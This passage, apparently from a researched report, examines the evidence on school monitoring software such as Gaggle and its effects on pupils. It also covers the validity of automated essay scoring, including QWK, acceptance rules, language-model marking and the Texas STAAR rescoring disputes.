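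If the underlying rate had been two deaths a year, the chance of four years without one would be about one in 3,000, so something probably changed. But districts tend to look for help after an unusually bad run. If the long-term rate was closer to one death every two years, four years without one would happen by chance about one time in seven. Clements had also set up a community task force on mental health before the software arrived, and she doesn't give Beacon full credit. The rescue is good evidence that an alert can bring an adult to a child in time, but the years without a suicide are much weaker evidence of Beacon's effect, because the task force might explain them equally well.

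Polk County, Florida, has the most detailed figures on what follows an alert. Nearly 500 Gaggle alerts there over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, or about one for every seven alerts, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). The examinations were carried out under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities hold a person who appears to be a danger to themselves or others.

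The figure of 72 children taken for examination doesn't show whether monitoring helped or harmed them, because an examination shows what an adult decided to do, not what was wrong with the child. A supporter of monitoring could see 72 children the district reached in time, while a critic could see 72 children taken away for something they had typed. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told WUSF that many children remember the experience as traumatic and unhelpful. To judge these cases, the district would need to know what the doctors concluded, whether the children got treatment, and whether somebody would have noticed them without the monitoring. It would also need to know what happened to the pupils behind the other 400 or so alerts.

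The 72 Gaggle cases average 18 a year. In the 2018–19 school year, the authorities held 258 Polk pupils under the Baker Act, about double the usual number, according to Bay News 9's *Number of Polk Students Held Under Baker Act Spiked Last Year* (2019). If the yearly total stayed near 258, more than 90 per cent of the pupils held came to the authorities' attention in some other way. The sheriff attributed the 2018–19 rise to people reporting more threats, so the total partly reflects how willing people are to call the police.

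Alert counts are even less informative. New Franklin, a Missouri district with about 400 pupils, uses the free version of Bark and has had hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, according to The Pitch.

Even an accurate alert may come late. Keith Herman, a professor of educational psychology at the University of Missouri, thinks monitoring software detects trouble "much farther downstream" than schools could. His team's system starts with a survey of pupils and leads to support at school or nearby. Clements, however, said that Beacon caught popular, sociable pupils before their behaviour changed, because "kids are more honest with Google". Both could be right, since the survey depends on pupils answering honestly and the software depends on them typing something revealing.

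### What pupils say they hold back

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or searches because somebody may be watching. The clearest evidence for it comes from adults. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the American government was collecting. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar drop in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Both findings come from records of what people did rather than from self-reports.

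Most of the evidence about pupils comes from surveys. The Center for Democracy & Technology has run the main series, but its published questions about attitudes changed from year to year.

| Survey | What people said | Pupils | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | They would feel uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online if they knew they were being monitored | about 60% | no figure |
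| 2021–22 school year | The benefits of monitoring outweigh the risks | 63% | 63% |
| 2022–23 school year | The benefits of monitoring outweigh the risks | 52% | 55% |

The 2021 figure comes from the literature review in *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024), and the other two rows come from Education Week (2023). For 2021–22, the slides for the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) list 1,008 teachers, 1,606 parents and pupil samples of 400 and 460. The 11-point drop in pupils' support was probably real, because even with only 400 pupils each year, chance would rarely produce a drop of more than about seven points.

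Since then opinion has been more divided than hostile. Laird and colleagues found that over the four school years from 2021–22, the share of pupils and of parents who felt comfortable with monitoring stayed between 49 and 68 per cent.

Only the 2021 question is about self-censorship, and it asks about a feeling in an imagined situation. A pupil could answer yes and carry on writing as before. Another might answer yes because he would think twice before posting something cruel, which most schools would welcome. THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021) nevertheless reported that the research had found a significant chilling effect on pupils' expression. K-12 Dive also summarised another study by the same group as showing a "chilling effect", but that study was based on interviews with 20 parents of high school pupils. Parents may notice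 that a child has become guarded, but they are unlikely to know what the child has stopped searching for.

Burke and colleagues did the most careful survey of attitudes, though it concerned software that scans pupils' public social media posts, not their school accounts. In October 2019 they questioned 206 people aged 18 to 22, 205 parents, 77 teachers and 41 school administrators. Respondents rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three covered benefits in dealing with violence, bullying and mental health, three covered the risks of lost privacy, misuse and discrimination, and one covered overall support. On overall support, the young adults averaged 3.84, just below neutral, while parents averaged 4.91, teachers 4.92 and administrators 4.76.

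The young adults were also the most polarised group. Some who opposed monitoring wrote that they feared it would erode pupils' trust in schools, or that constant surveillance would itself do harm. But their average age was 21, so most were probably looking back on school. They belonged to commercial survey panels, and the researchers discarded 161 of 690 responses as poor quality. None of the seven statements was about whether people had changed what they wrote or searched for.

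Zoe Reiland, a pupil in the Owasso district in Oklahoma, told The Hechinger Report that she felt "freaked out" when she learned that the district used Gaggle, which her parents had not known either. She stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, because she did not want the office to call her in. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. Opponents of monitoring fear cases like hers, in which a pupil who is in no danger loses an ordinary way of learning about her own body.

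Even pupils who have done nothing wrong can feel this pressure, because the software can detect text they decide not to send. At a West Palm Beach school testing Lightspeed Alert, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher and quickly deleted it. The school removed them from class within minutes, WUSF reported. The school had reason to act, but a pupil who hears the story may conclude that drafts are no longer private.

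### What pupils do when they know

Nobody seems to have tested pupils as Penney tested Wikipedia readers, even though the data exist. Monitoring companies keep logs of pupils' searches, and in many districts families suddenly learned about the software through a news story, a letter or a school board meeting. A researcher could count searches about depression, contraception or sexuality before and after families found out, and compare the change with that in a district where nothing was announced. This would be the difference-in-differences method again, applied to searches instead of deaths. Most pupils in the 2025 survey by Laird and colleagues said that their school monitored them, so people in many districts probably already know about the monitoring.

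Such a study would have to distinguish pupils who fall silent from those who turn to places that aren't monitored. A girl who stops asking Google about her period on a school laptop and asks on her phone has lost little, but one who has no phone may have nowhere else to ask. Burke and colleagues cite a review of interview studies in which pupils said that school cameras often moved risky behaviour to places with less coverage, such as toilets. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, similarly described pupils finding ways around Gaggle.

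Either response weakens the software as a safeguard. Suppose it would catch 80 per cent of pupils in danger if nobody knew about it, but 40 per cent of those pupils stop using their school accounts for anything personal once they find out. It would then catch 48 per cent. RAND and the American Academy of Pediatrics rightly want schools to tell families about monitoring, but the better a school informs them, the less the software may find. Secrecy would keep detection higher but would cause the kind of breach of trust that led Durham, North Carolina, to drop Gaggle.

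Monitoring has not silenced all pupils, since Gaggle's alerts in Vancouver included diaries and poems. The alerts don't show how many pupils knew that somebody was reading, or what others left out. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* (Adrian, Coifman and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of a prototype, designed with pupils, that used machine learning to look for suicide risk in social media data. Pupils and staff liked the idea of help suited to each person, but they were less enthusiastic because they worried about private messages and the prototype was limited.

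Odis Johnson and Jason Jabbari studied school surveillance by cameras and searches, rather than software, using a national survey that followed American pupils who were in tenth grade in 2002. They compared pupils at schools with many security measures to similar pupils at schools with few. Those in the high-surveillance schools had lower maths scores and were more likely to be suspended and less likely to go to college. Surveillance may not have caused these outcomes, because schools with more disorder also install more cameras, and the researchers could adjust only for differences that the survey had recorded. If it did, suspensions may explain part of the effect, because staff who watch more closely find more to punish. Neither the result nor that explanation transfers easily to a program that reads essays.

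Burke and colleagues also review a study in which pupils felt safer at schools with cameras outside the building, but less safe and less supported at schools with cameras indoors. The outdoor cameras are presumably there to spot strangers, whereas the indoor ones monitor pupils. Software that monitors pupils' accounts is more like an indoor camera, but it also records what pupils write to themselves.

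### Pupils who want somebody to read

Some pupils respond to being watched by speaking up. The Highline pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages meant for the member of staff reading them. For a child whose phone somebody else controls, a school document may be one of the few safe places to write. Other pupils may do the same without telling anybody, and their alerts would look no different from those about pupils who didn't know they were being monitored.

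The same software could silence Zoe Reiland and help the Highline pupil speak up, so the Highline case does not refute the chilling effect. How a pupil responds probably depends on who she thinks will read the message and what she expects them to do. Pupils who have seen alerts lead to counselling have a reason to write, while those who have seen a classmate suspended, or outed to a hostile family, have a reason to keep quiet. Nobody has compared how pupils behave in schools that respond in these different ways, although districts that record what follows each alert could begin to do so.

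A school could also let pupils contact an adult directly, for example through a laptop button that opens a message to a counsellor, without having to monitor everybody else's work. That would help a child who has decided to ask for help, as the Highline pupil had, but it would do less for the pupil in Neosho, who told nobody and typed a question about medicine into a search engine.

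## When agreement with human markers makes a score valid

Few researchers have followed what happens to children after an alert. Essay marking has been studied far more, but nearly all of the evidence is about how closely an engine's marks match a person's. Companies and states usually report this match as a single number. A high number is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the mark is a sound reason to put a pupil in a remedial class or withhold a diploma.

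### How researchers measure agreement

The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the disagreement between two sets of marks with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it squares each difference so that large ones count for more:

QWK = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j)] ÷ [Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j)].

Here O(i, j) is the number of essays that got mark i from the person and mark j from the engine. E(i, j) is the number expected if the engine's marks were shuffled at random among the essays. It equals the number of essays the person gave mark i, times the number the engine gave mark j, divided by the total number of essays. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

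The table shows invented marks for 100 essays on a four-point scale.

| Person's mark | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Engine gives 3 | Engine gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The engine matches the person on 64 essays and is one point off on the other 36, so the squared differences add up to 36. If the two sets of scores were paired at random, 20 × 20 ÷ 100 = 4 essays would get a 1 from the person and a 4 from the engine, each adding 3² = 9 to the chance total. All the score combinations together add up to 210, so QWK is 1 − 36 ÷ 210, or 0.83.

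If a fault made the engine give a 1 to one of the essays that both had marked 4, the squared differences would rise from 36 to 45, the chance total would stay at 210, and QWK would drop noticeably, to 0.79. Most people would still call that good agreement. If the same thing happened to one essay in a thousand, QWK would fall by only 0.004. Texas had 3.2 million essays in spring 2024, so one in a thousand there would be 3,200 essays.

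QWK also depends on how varied the essays are. If a person and an engine each gave half of a group of similar essays a 2 and the other half a 3, and agreed on 64 out of 100, QWK would be only 0.28. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021), a review for the testing company ACT, quotes the test publisher CTB, which found that an engine could have a high QWK but give the same score as a human marker less often than two human markers gave the same score. CTB therefore also checked whether the engine's rate of exact agreement was more than five percentage points below the human markers' rate.

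### What validity means

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* contains the main professional rules for testing in the United States. AERA, APA and NCME, which are associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, publish it jointly. The current edition, from 2014, defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses (quoted in Shepard, 2016). Under this definition, validity is a property of a claim about a pupil, based on a mark and made for a particular purpose, rather than of a test or scoring engine.

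The definition owes a great deal to the psychologist Samuel Messick. In 1989 Messick described validity as an "integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions that people draw from scores and the actions they take. Messick later separated six aspects of that judgement:

- whether the test covers the right content
- whether pupils and markers use the mental processes it is meant to involve
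- whether the scoring reflects the structure of the ability
- whether results hold across tasks and markers
- how the scores relate to other measures
- what consequences follow from using them

Agreement between an engine and a person bears mainly on the fourth of these.

Some theorists think Messick confused a scientific question, whether a score measures writing, with a policy question, whether a school should use that score to decide who graduates. Shepard defends Messick's joint definition, arguing that interpretation and use are one idea and that researchers have to ask whether a test is adequate for a specific purpose. I suspect the choice of definition matters less for a school than the intensity of the debate suggests, because somebody has to justify using the score under either one. But the joint definition does make it harder for a company to validate only the measurement and leave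 the customer to justify the use.

Michael Kane turned these principles into a procedure in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, which proposes writing out the reasoning that leads from what a pupil did to what somebody concludes, and then testing it like any other argument. Kane's later paper *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* adds that more ambitious claims need more support. For example, a mark that only suggests what to revise needs less evidence than one that decides whether a pupil graduates.

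The three associations are revising the 2014 Standards. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that measurement specialists' suggestions for changes included AI, machine learning and automation. The 2014 edition covers automated scoring, but NCME's *Testing Standards* acknowledges a tension between companies' proprietary algorithms and the need for people who use the marks to evaluate those algorithms. NCME's *President's Message* for June 2026 said a draft was on track for public comment in early autumn.

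### One essay, four links

A 15-year-old boy writes an essay for a state test, and the scoring engine gives it 2 out of 4. The pass mark is 3, so his school puts him in remedial English. Kane's method breaks the reasoning behind that decision into four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

The scoring link runs from the essay to the mark. To support it, the state needs evidence that trained markers applying the rubric would also have given the essay a 2, and QWK helps provide that. Agreement figures come mostly from typical essays, so if the boy had written his argument as a letter from an exhausted alarm clock, the state would also need to know how the engine handles unusual answers. Under the Standards, as Wood and colleagues quote them, developers should also document the characteristics of answers at each mark, and the theory and evidence behind the algorithm. An engine that depended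 mostly on word count would not meet this requirement, even if its marks were close to those of human markers.

The generalisation link runs from this mark to the mark he would usually get on essays of this kind. He may have had a bad morning, or no opinion about start times. In the Standards, differences between markers and differences between tasks are separate sources of error, and high agreement between markers does not guarantee that pupils' scores are reliable. The figures from Attali and Burstein show how much this matters, since the correlation between e-rater's marks for two essays by the same pupil was only 0.59. The usual formula for the reliability of several essays together is

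reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of essays and r is the correlation between two of them. With r at 0.59, two essays give 0.74 and four give 0.85.

A state that wanted a more reliable result would therefore do better to set the boy more essays than to perfect its engine. Software makes each extra essay cheaper to mark, but engines need training on each new question, and the Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* concludes that "every item is its own research project". Budgets and timetables allow little of this training.

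The extrapolation link runs from test essays to writing in general, including coursework, job applications and letters of complaint. To support it, researchers check whether the engine's marks track other evidence about the same pupils as closely as human marks do. That evidence might be their English grades or their results on other parts of the test. According to the Standards, this link breaks when a score leaves out part of the construct, the ability it is meant to measure, or picks up something that isn't part of it. If the boy argues well and spells badly, and the engine responds mostly to spelling, then his 2 is a fairly accurate measure of his spelling but not of his writing in general.

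The decision link runs from his writing ability to his placement in the remedial class. To support this link, the state needs evidence that the pass mark is in the right place and that pupils below it learn more in the remedial class than they would have in the lesson it replaces. Testing the engine can't provide this evidence. Evidence that supports one use also doesn't carry over to another, so even if a test works well for placing pupils in courses, a state would need new evidence before using it to judge their teachers.

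The Standards require evidence for every link in the chain, even when one link has strong support. In the boy's case, a QWK of 0.95 would support one link and leave the other three unexamined.

### The acceptance rules of 2012

Testing companies still need a rule for deciding whether an engine's marks are close enough to people's. They most often use the one in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by the ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer. The table applies the rule's thresholds to the invented engine, assuming that two people marking the same essays would reach a QWK of 0.88.

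| Measure | Rule | Invented engine | With the misread essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK between engine and person | at least 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Loss compared with two people | no more than 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Difference in average mark, in standard deviations | no more than 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The same difference within any group of pupils | no more than 0.10 | not known | not known |

The engine that gave a top essay the bottom mark would still pass. That is reasonable for a rule for judging averages, but it leaves a state needing some other way to find severe errors in individual scores.

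The 0.70 threshold is partly a convention. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that people justify it by squaring it, since a correlation of 0.70 means that the engine's marks account for about half of the variation in the human ones. The rule about loss exists because 0.70 can be too lenient. If two human markers reach 0.90 with each other, an engine at 0.75 passes the fixed threshold even though it agrees with a human marker much less than a second person does.

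On the invented scale, an engine could also mark 15 essays in 100 a point too low, and none too high, and still meet the rule on average marks. For a group of pupils with a similar spread of marks, the limit is about 10 in 100. CTB tightened the overall limit from 0.15 to 0.12 because a large overall gap makes it more likely that some group will exceed its own limit.

Williamson and colleagues did not intend these numbers to be the whole test. They asked for five kinds of evidence:

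- the engine suits the purpose of the test
- its marks agree with human marks
- its marks relate to independent measures
- the results hold across tasks and versions of the test
- the consequences are acceptable, for pupils overall and for groups of them

This is close to Kane's chain, with agreement as one of five items. They also wrote the guidelines for engines that complement human marking in high-stakes tests. In the most cautious arrangement they list, the engine only checks a person's mark, and a second person reads the essay if the two differ too much. In a less cautious one, the pupil's score combines the person's mark and the engine's. New Jersey has gone further than either, and software alone marks most essays there.

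States tend to publish the numbers that are easiest to calculate. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024) evaluates the state's engine by exact agreement, quadratic weighted kappa and the standardised difference in average marks. All three measures concern the scoring link.

### New proposals for language models

Language models make the scoring link harder to support. Nobody can list the features a model used, and it may mark the same essay differently on another day, after a small change to its instructions, or after the company updates it. A state would need to test for each of these variations, as well as everything it tests in an older engine. Human marks are still the standard of comparison, as Lorié and Dadey's condition for live use requires.

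Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested how much the instructions matter. They had five freely downloadable models mark nearly 40,000 essays without any training on marked examples. Some essays had a single overall mark, and others had separate marks for traits such as grammar and organisation. The instructions gave the model either the full text of the rubric or only the scale and the names of any traits. The table shows the QWK for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B.

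| Essays | Short instructions | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| American pupils in grades 6 to 10, one overall mark | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| English learners, six traits | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Learners of English as a foreign language, three traits | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The full rubric improved the overall mark but usually made the trait marks worse. This is odd because marks are supposed to depend on the rubric. A teacher who pastes in the whole rubric, as advised, may get a better total but less trustworthy marks for grammar and cohesion. The largest model tested did no better than the 70B model, despite having nearly six times as many parameters.

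None of the models reached 0.70. They are older than the best models of late 2026, and 2026 work on national school-leaving essays found that language models agreed with human markers about as closely as the markers agreed with each other, so 0.60 shouldn't be treated as an upper limit. The effect of the instructions is more likely to hold for newer models. An agreement figure applies only to the model, instructions and kind of essay it was measured with, so a school that changes any of them needs a new figure.

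The models also marked harshly, especially on traits such as grammar and conventions. Kucia and colleagues propose that users first correct for this by having people mark a small sample, finding the difference between the model's average and theirs, and adjusting all the model's marks by that difference. A very small sample is often enough to detect the bias in grammar and similar traits, but traits such as organisation usually need a much larger one.

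The proposal to add a constant to every mark is sensible and easy to apply, but it corrects only the average. On the American pupils' essays with the full rubric, the best model's average was already within 0.05 of a point of the human average, yet its agreement with the human markers (QWK) was still 0.60. The remaining disagreement is about which essays are better than others, and adding a constant doesn't change their order.

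By August 2026 NCME had set up a task force on responsible AI, which plans to produce briefs and checklists for people who run tests. Its subjects include validity and appropriate use.

### Matching people for the wrong reasons

A program that only counts words could satisfy most of the 2012 rules. When two sets of marks have the same average and the same spread, QWK equals their correlation. Suppose essay length has a correlation of 0.70 with the human mark on some question. A developer could rescale the word counts to the average and spread of the human marks and get an engine with a QWK of about 0.70 and no difference in average. The engine would also pass the rule on loss if the QWK between two human markers is 0.80 or less. It might fail the rule on groups, but only if some group tends to write shorter essays of the same quality.

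Agreement figures alone cannot rule out such an engine, although no state would knowingly buy one and real engines measure far more than length. Researchers therefore need evidence about how an engine arrives at its marks. The Standards apply this concern to human judges too, who should use the criteria and ignore irrelevant things such as handwriting.

Wood and colleagues describe a test that Powers, Escoffery and Duchnowski suggested in 2015, in which some people mark the essays slowly and carefully and others skim them. An engine that responds to the quality of the writing should agree better with the careful readers, while one that responds to length and tidiness might agree better with the skimmers.

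People also make mistakes that an engine can learn. Besides the halo effect, ETS lists stereotyping of groups of pupils and drift in standards over time. In 2002, Yang and colleagues warned, in a passage that Wood and colleagues quote, that an engine that agrees completely with one person may have copied that person's errors and biases.

Much of this problem goes away if an engine learns from many markers. One marker's bad afternoon looks like noise in the training data, and the engine learns what the markers have in common. It can then be a better guide to the consensus than any single person, which its QWK against a single person will not reveal. Casabianca and colleagues studied a measure that allows for this. It compares the engine with the "true score", the average mark an essay would get if a great many people marked it:

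PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between the engine's mark and the true score) ÷ (variance of the true scores).

PRMSE stands for proportional reduction in mean-squared error, and its maximum is 1. Nobody observes true scores, but researchers can estimate how closely an engine tracks them from essays that two people have marked. They divide the correlation between the engine and one person by the square root of the correlation between the two people. If the engine's correlation with a person is 0.72 and the correlation between two people is 0.64, the engine's correlation with the true score is 0.72 ÷ 0.8 = 0.90, so the engine is more accurate than its correlation with one person suggested.

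The new measure, PRMSE, can also reveal problems that other measures miss. Casabianca and colleagues mention one test question where QWK was 0.86 and the averages differed by only 0.01, both comfortably acceptable, but PRMSE was only 0.25, which indicates poor prediction. Testing companies have no agreed pass level for PRMSE, and calculating it requires paying for second markers. In the data Casabianca and colleagues used, only 568 of 11,532 pupils had two human marks.

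But the true score is still a human average, and averaging removes only the errors that markers don't share. If every marker scores writing with long words slightly too high, the average will also be too high, and an engine that reproduces it exactly will have a perfect PRMSE.

A language model's marks can agree with human ones even when the model hardly separates one rubric category from another. Huang and colleagues found this weak separation across the 25 models they studied, including those closest to human markers. Among the seven models whose marks had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the human ones, strengthening the internal pattern for the category that had been spoiled gained only 0.011 of a point more than strengthening the pattern for a different category, about the same as in the whole group.

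Two other results suggest that the models rely on surface features. Strengthening the pattern for spelling and punctuation raised marks the most. The models also had a clearly distinct pattern for the relevance of the argument, which counts only in the longest essays, but strengthening it had no detectable effect on the mark. So a model may contain information about whether an argument is relevant but make little use of it in marking. Huang and colleagues think their findings suggest this but don't prove it, and the evidence for each pattern came from at most 12 pairs of essays.

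The human markers had given these essays only overall marks, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had copied the halo effect from people. Either way, they recommend against treating a model's marks for separate criteria as separate judgements until someone has tested whether those marks can vary independently.

That advice also applies outside Taiwan. In Australia, Measurement Incorporated's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* reports that the company's engine, a descendant of Page's program, gave marks equivalent to human readers' on all ten criteria of the national writing test. The company evaluated its own engine, and it notes that human marking limits how good the engine can become. Even if the finding is correct, the marks could match because the human readers and the engine made ten separate judgements, or because both recorded the same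 general impression ten times.

### Feedback, state averages and graduation

Rotou and Rupp (2020) argue in *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice* that whether an engine is ready for use depends on its purpose, the design of the test and the quality of the human marks. The frameworks do not establish in general whether software can replace a teacher's judgement, and in the invented table the answer varies with the use.

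Classroom feedback is the least demanding use of automated marking. Software that tells a pupil her second paragraph lacks evidence can be wrong fairly often without much harm, provided that her teacher also reads the essay and she can ignore bad advice. It should be judged by whether pupils write better afterwards. Wood and colleagues quote a review with encouraging results. In one study, students who received automated feedback on summaries got higher grades, spent more than twice as long on writing and revising, and kept the skills they had learned. In another, students who received automated feedback improved by 0.9 of a standard deviation compared with a control group, which is a very large effect.

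*Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, predicts the opposite. The association argues that if nobody thinks pupils' writing is worth reading, pupils will conclude that it isn't worth the effort. In Messick's terms, this is a matter of validity because it is a consequence of using the score. Both predictions could be right, since pupils may work harder for quick feedback on a draft that a teacher will read, and less hard when software is the only reader.

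For a state test that reports on schools, the results in the table look excellent, because the engine and the person give the same average and their disagreements cancel out. The main concern for such a test is bias that doesn't cancel, including any change from one year to the next. An engine 0.15 of a standard deviation harsher than the people it replaced would pass the 2012 rule, and newspapers might report that children's writing had got worse. Improvements to an engine cause the same problem. The Center for Assessment notes that simulations show scores may become less comparable over time, and that research on real tests is still needed.

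The same table is worrying when the decision is about one pupil. With a pass mark of 3, the engine and the person disagree about whether 12 of the 100 pupils passed. Of the 30 pupils who, like the boy with the essay on school hours, got a 2 from the engine, six would have passed if the person had marked them. A state could find those six by having a person read just the 30 essays. But two people would also disagree about some pupils, so a second reading would replace some errors with others.

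A graduation rule needs more than that, because even a perfect mark would describe only one essay written on one morning. A teacher who has read the boy's work all year has much better evidence for the generalisation and extrapolation links than any engine that has marked a single test. The frameworks apply to teachers too. In Quinn's experiment a child's name changed the mark, which is a failure of the scoring link, and few schools check their teachers' marks against each other as a state checks its engine. A school could count both the teacher's record of the year's work and a test mark, and have a person look closely at any pupil for whom the two lead to different conclusions.

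## Errors found when states marked essays by machine

Schools in Texas and Massachusetts raised concerns about the marks that scoring engines gave pupils' essays, and both states had to correct some of those marks. In Massachusetts, a technical fault gave some essays badly wrong marks. In Texas, districts say the engine marks many pupils too low year after year, but the evidence for that is much more mixed.

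### The rise in zeros in Texas

After Texas began using its scoring engine in December 2023, zeros jumped on one high school English test, which the state attributed mainly to pupils retaking it. Complaints continued in the spring. Stephanie Elizalde, superintendent of the Dallas schools, said that 45 to 50 per cent of pupils, depending on the grade, were getting zeros for their writing, according to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system*. The state agreed that zeros had risen but blamed the new rubric, which gives zero to a grammatically perfect essay if it is off topic, whereas the old one gave some credit for any attempt at an answer.

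The spring 2024 random sample helps check this. The people who marked it did not see the engine's marks, so the engine cannot have caused the zeros they gave. The table compares the human and engine marks for ideas, which are out of six.

| Grade | Zeros from people | Zeros from the engine | Average from people | Average from the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 26% | 1.93 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 24% | 18% | 2.51 | 2.63 |
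| 5 | 47% | 38% | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 33% | 27% | 2.57 | 2.52 |
| 7 | 21% | 20% | 2.57 | 2.66 |
| 8 | 22% | 19% | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| 9 (English I) | 32% | 28% | 2.47 | 2.56 |
| 10 (English II) | 23% | 21% | 2.80 | 2.91 |

In every grade, human scorers gave more zeros for ideas than the engine did. For conventions, they gave about as many or more. This supports the state's claim that the engine was not to blame, though the cause could be either a real decline in pupils' writing or a harsher rubric.

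Cambium, which makes the engine, ran the comparison itself and had retrained the engine on about a sixth of the same essays. The retraining probably matters little, because on essays held back from it the engine still gave no more zeros for ideas than people did in seven of the eight grades. A bigger weakness is that the sample leaves out the essays to which the software gave an automatic zero, about a tenth of the total. Any unfair zeros would most likely be among them.

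### Dallas's challenges and the lawsuit

Texas allows parents and districts to ask for a person to rescore an answer. The state charges $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises, and it never lowers a score. Dallas requested rescoring of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, and about 43 per cent gained points. In 2025 it sent 5,420 tests for rescoring and 35 per cent received higher scores, the Longview News-Journal reported. Elizalde said one time might be an outlier, but she considered two a pattern. At Thomas Jefferson High School, rescoring raised the scores of 22 of 59 tests and moved seven pupils from failing to passing in English.

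In August 2024 five Texas districts sued to stop the state from publishing its A–F ratings of schools, which depend heavily on test results, and 28 more joined them. The Texas Tribune reported that the districts questioned whether the results were valid now that software was marking essays. A trial judge blocked the ratings, but in July 2025 the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the case in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025).

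The court decided the case on immunity. Texans can sue the education commissioner only for acting outside the law, and state law does not specify whether people or machines must mark the tests. The law does require a committee of independent experts to find the tests valid and reliable, and the committee had done so. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the engine was accurate, a question it called "an important and highly technical issue".

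The court did comment on the evidence, and its comments went against the districts. They had offered no expert testimony, while the state had called members of its advisory committee. One of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard, said that the engine did better than a second human reader would have. The court also reasoned that the scores that had risen on rescoring showed only that a person and the engine had disagreed, not which of them was right.

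That reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to the state's case. Texas calls its engine accurate because it agrees with human markers, but that agreement can't settle the matter if a human mark that contradicts the engine doesn't. The court made a stronger point when it said that a state that asks more than 100 million test questions will always get a few strange results.

One judge dissented in part and would have let the districts seek more data from the state. The majority thought the request, which covered several years of scores and rescoring records, was far too broad. The case ended before the districts' own experts could test the state's figures.

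### Arlington's ratings

Arlington, a district between Dallas and Fort Worth, challenged the 2025 marks on a similar scale. It sent 4,370 rescoring requests in June, but the state told it in late July that a problem at the agency would keep the new scores out of that year's ratings, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal*. The state published the ratings in August without the new scores. According to figures published by Arlington ISD, rescoring had raised the scores of 935 pupils and moved 616 of them up a performance level, and 39 pupils now met the criteria for graduation.

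The district appealed and won in December. Arlington ISD (2025) announced that six schools went up a letter grade and 38 improved their overall score or one of the component scores. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* explains that those 38 schools gained points but not a full letter, though news reports sometimes describe them as having received better ratings.

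Berry Elementary's change from an F to a D matters because a school that fails five years in a row can trigger a state takeover of its whole district. The state had acknowledged in a letter that several of Arlington's ratings were inaccurate. The immediate cause was that the agency had left out corrected scores. That was an administrative failure, whether a person or a machine had given the original marks.

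### Texas in 2026

Since the December 2025 high school tests, Texas has automatically had a person re-mark the essay of any pupil who is one point short of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. A new law requires this only from 2027–28, when a different test replaces the current one. The agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says districts will not have to pay for the rescoring.

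Under this policy, people reread essays that just failed but not those that just passed. They can correct a failing score that was a point too harsh, but a pupil who passed because the engine was a point too generous still passes. The policy will therefore raise pass rates even if the engine is as likely to be too generous as too harsh.

Texas schools' requests for STAAR rescoring tripled in spring 2026, Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. The state received 64,489 requests, up from 21,620 the year before, and raised more than 13,300 reading scores, according to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). Arlington ISD (2026) reported that it now sends essays for rescoring every year, and that it challenged 3,268, of which 22 per cent received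 higher scores.

The largest correction of the summer came after the state released its ratings on 14 August, when about 27,200 pupils gained credit on questions that ask them to type a number, a word or a phrase. The agency said the engine had marked none of these answers. Content experts had reviewed answers that did not fit the original, rigid marking rules, such as "ferst" for "first", an example a spokesperson gave. The Texas Tribune reported that nine schools and five districts got better letter grades as a result. That year's rescoring of written answers found about half as many pupils who had missed out on credit.

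### What "a third went up" measures

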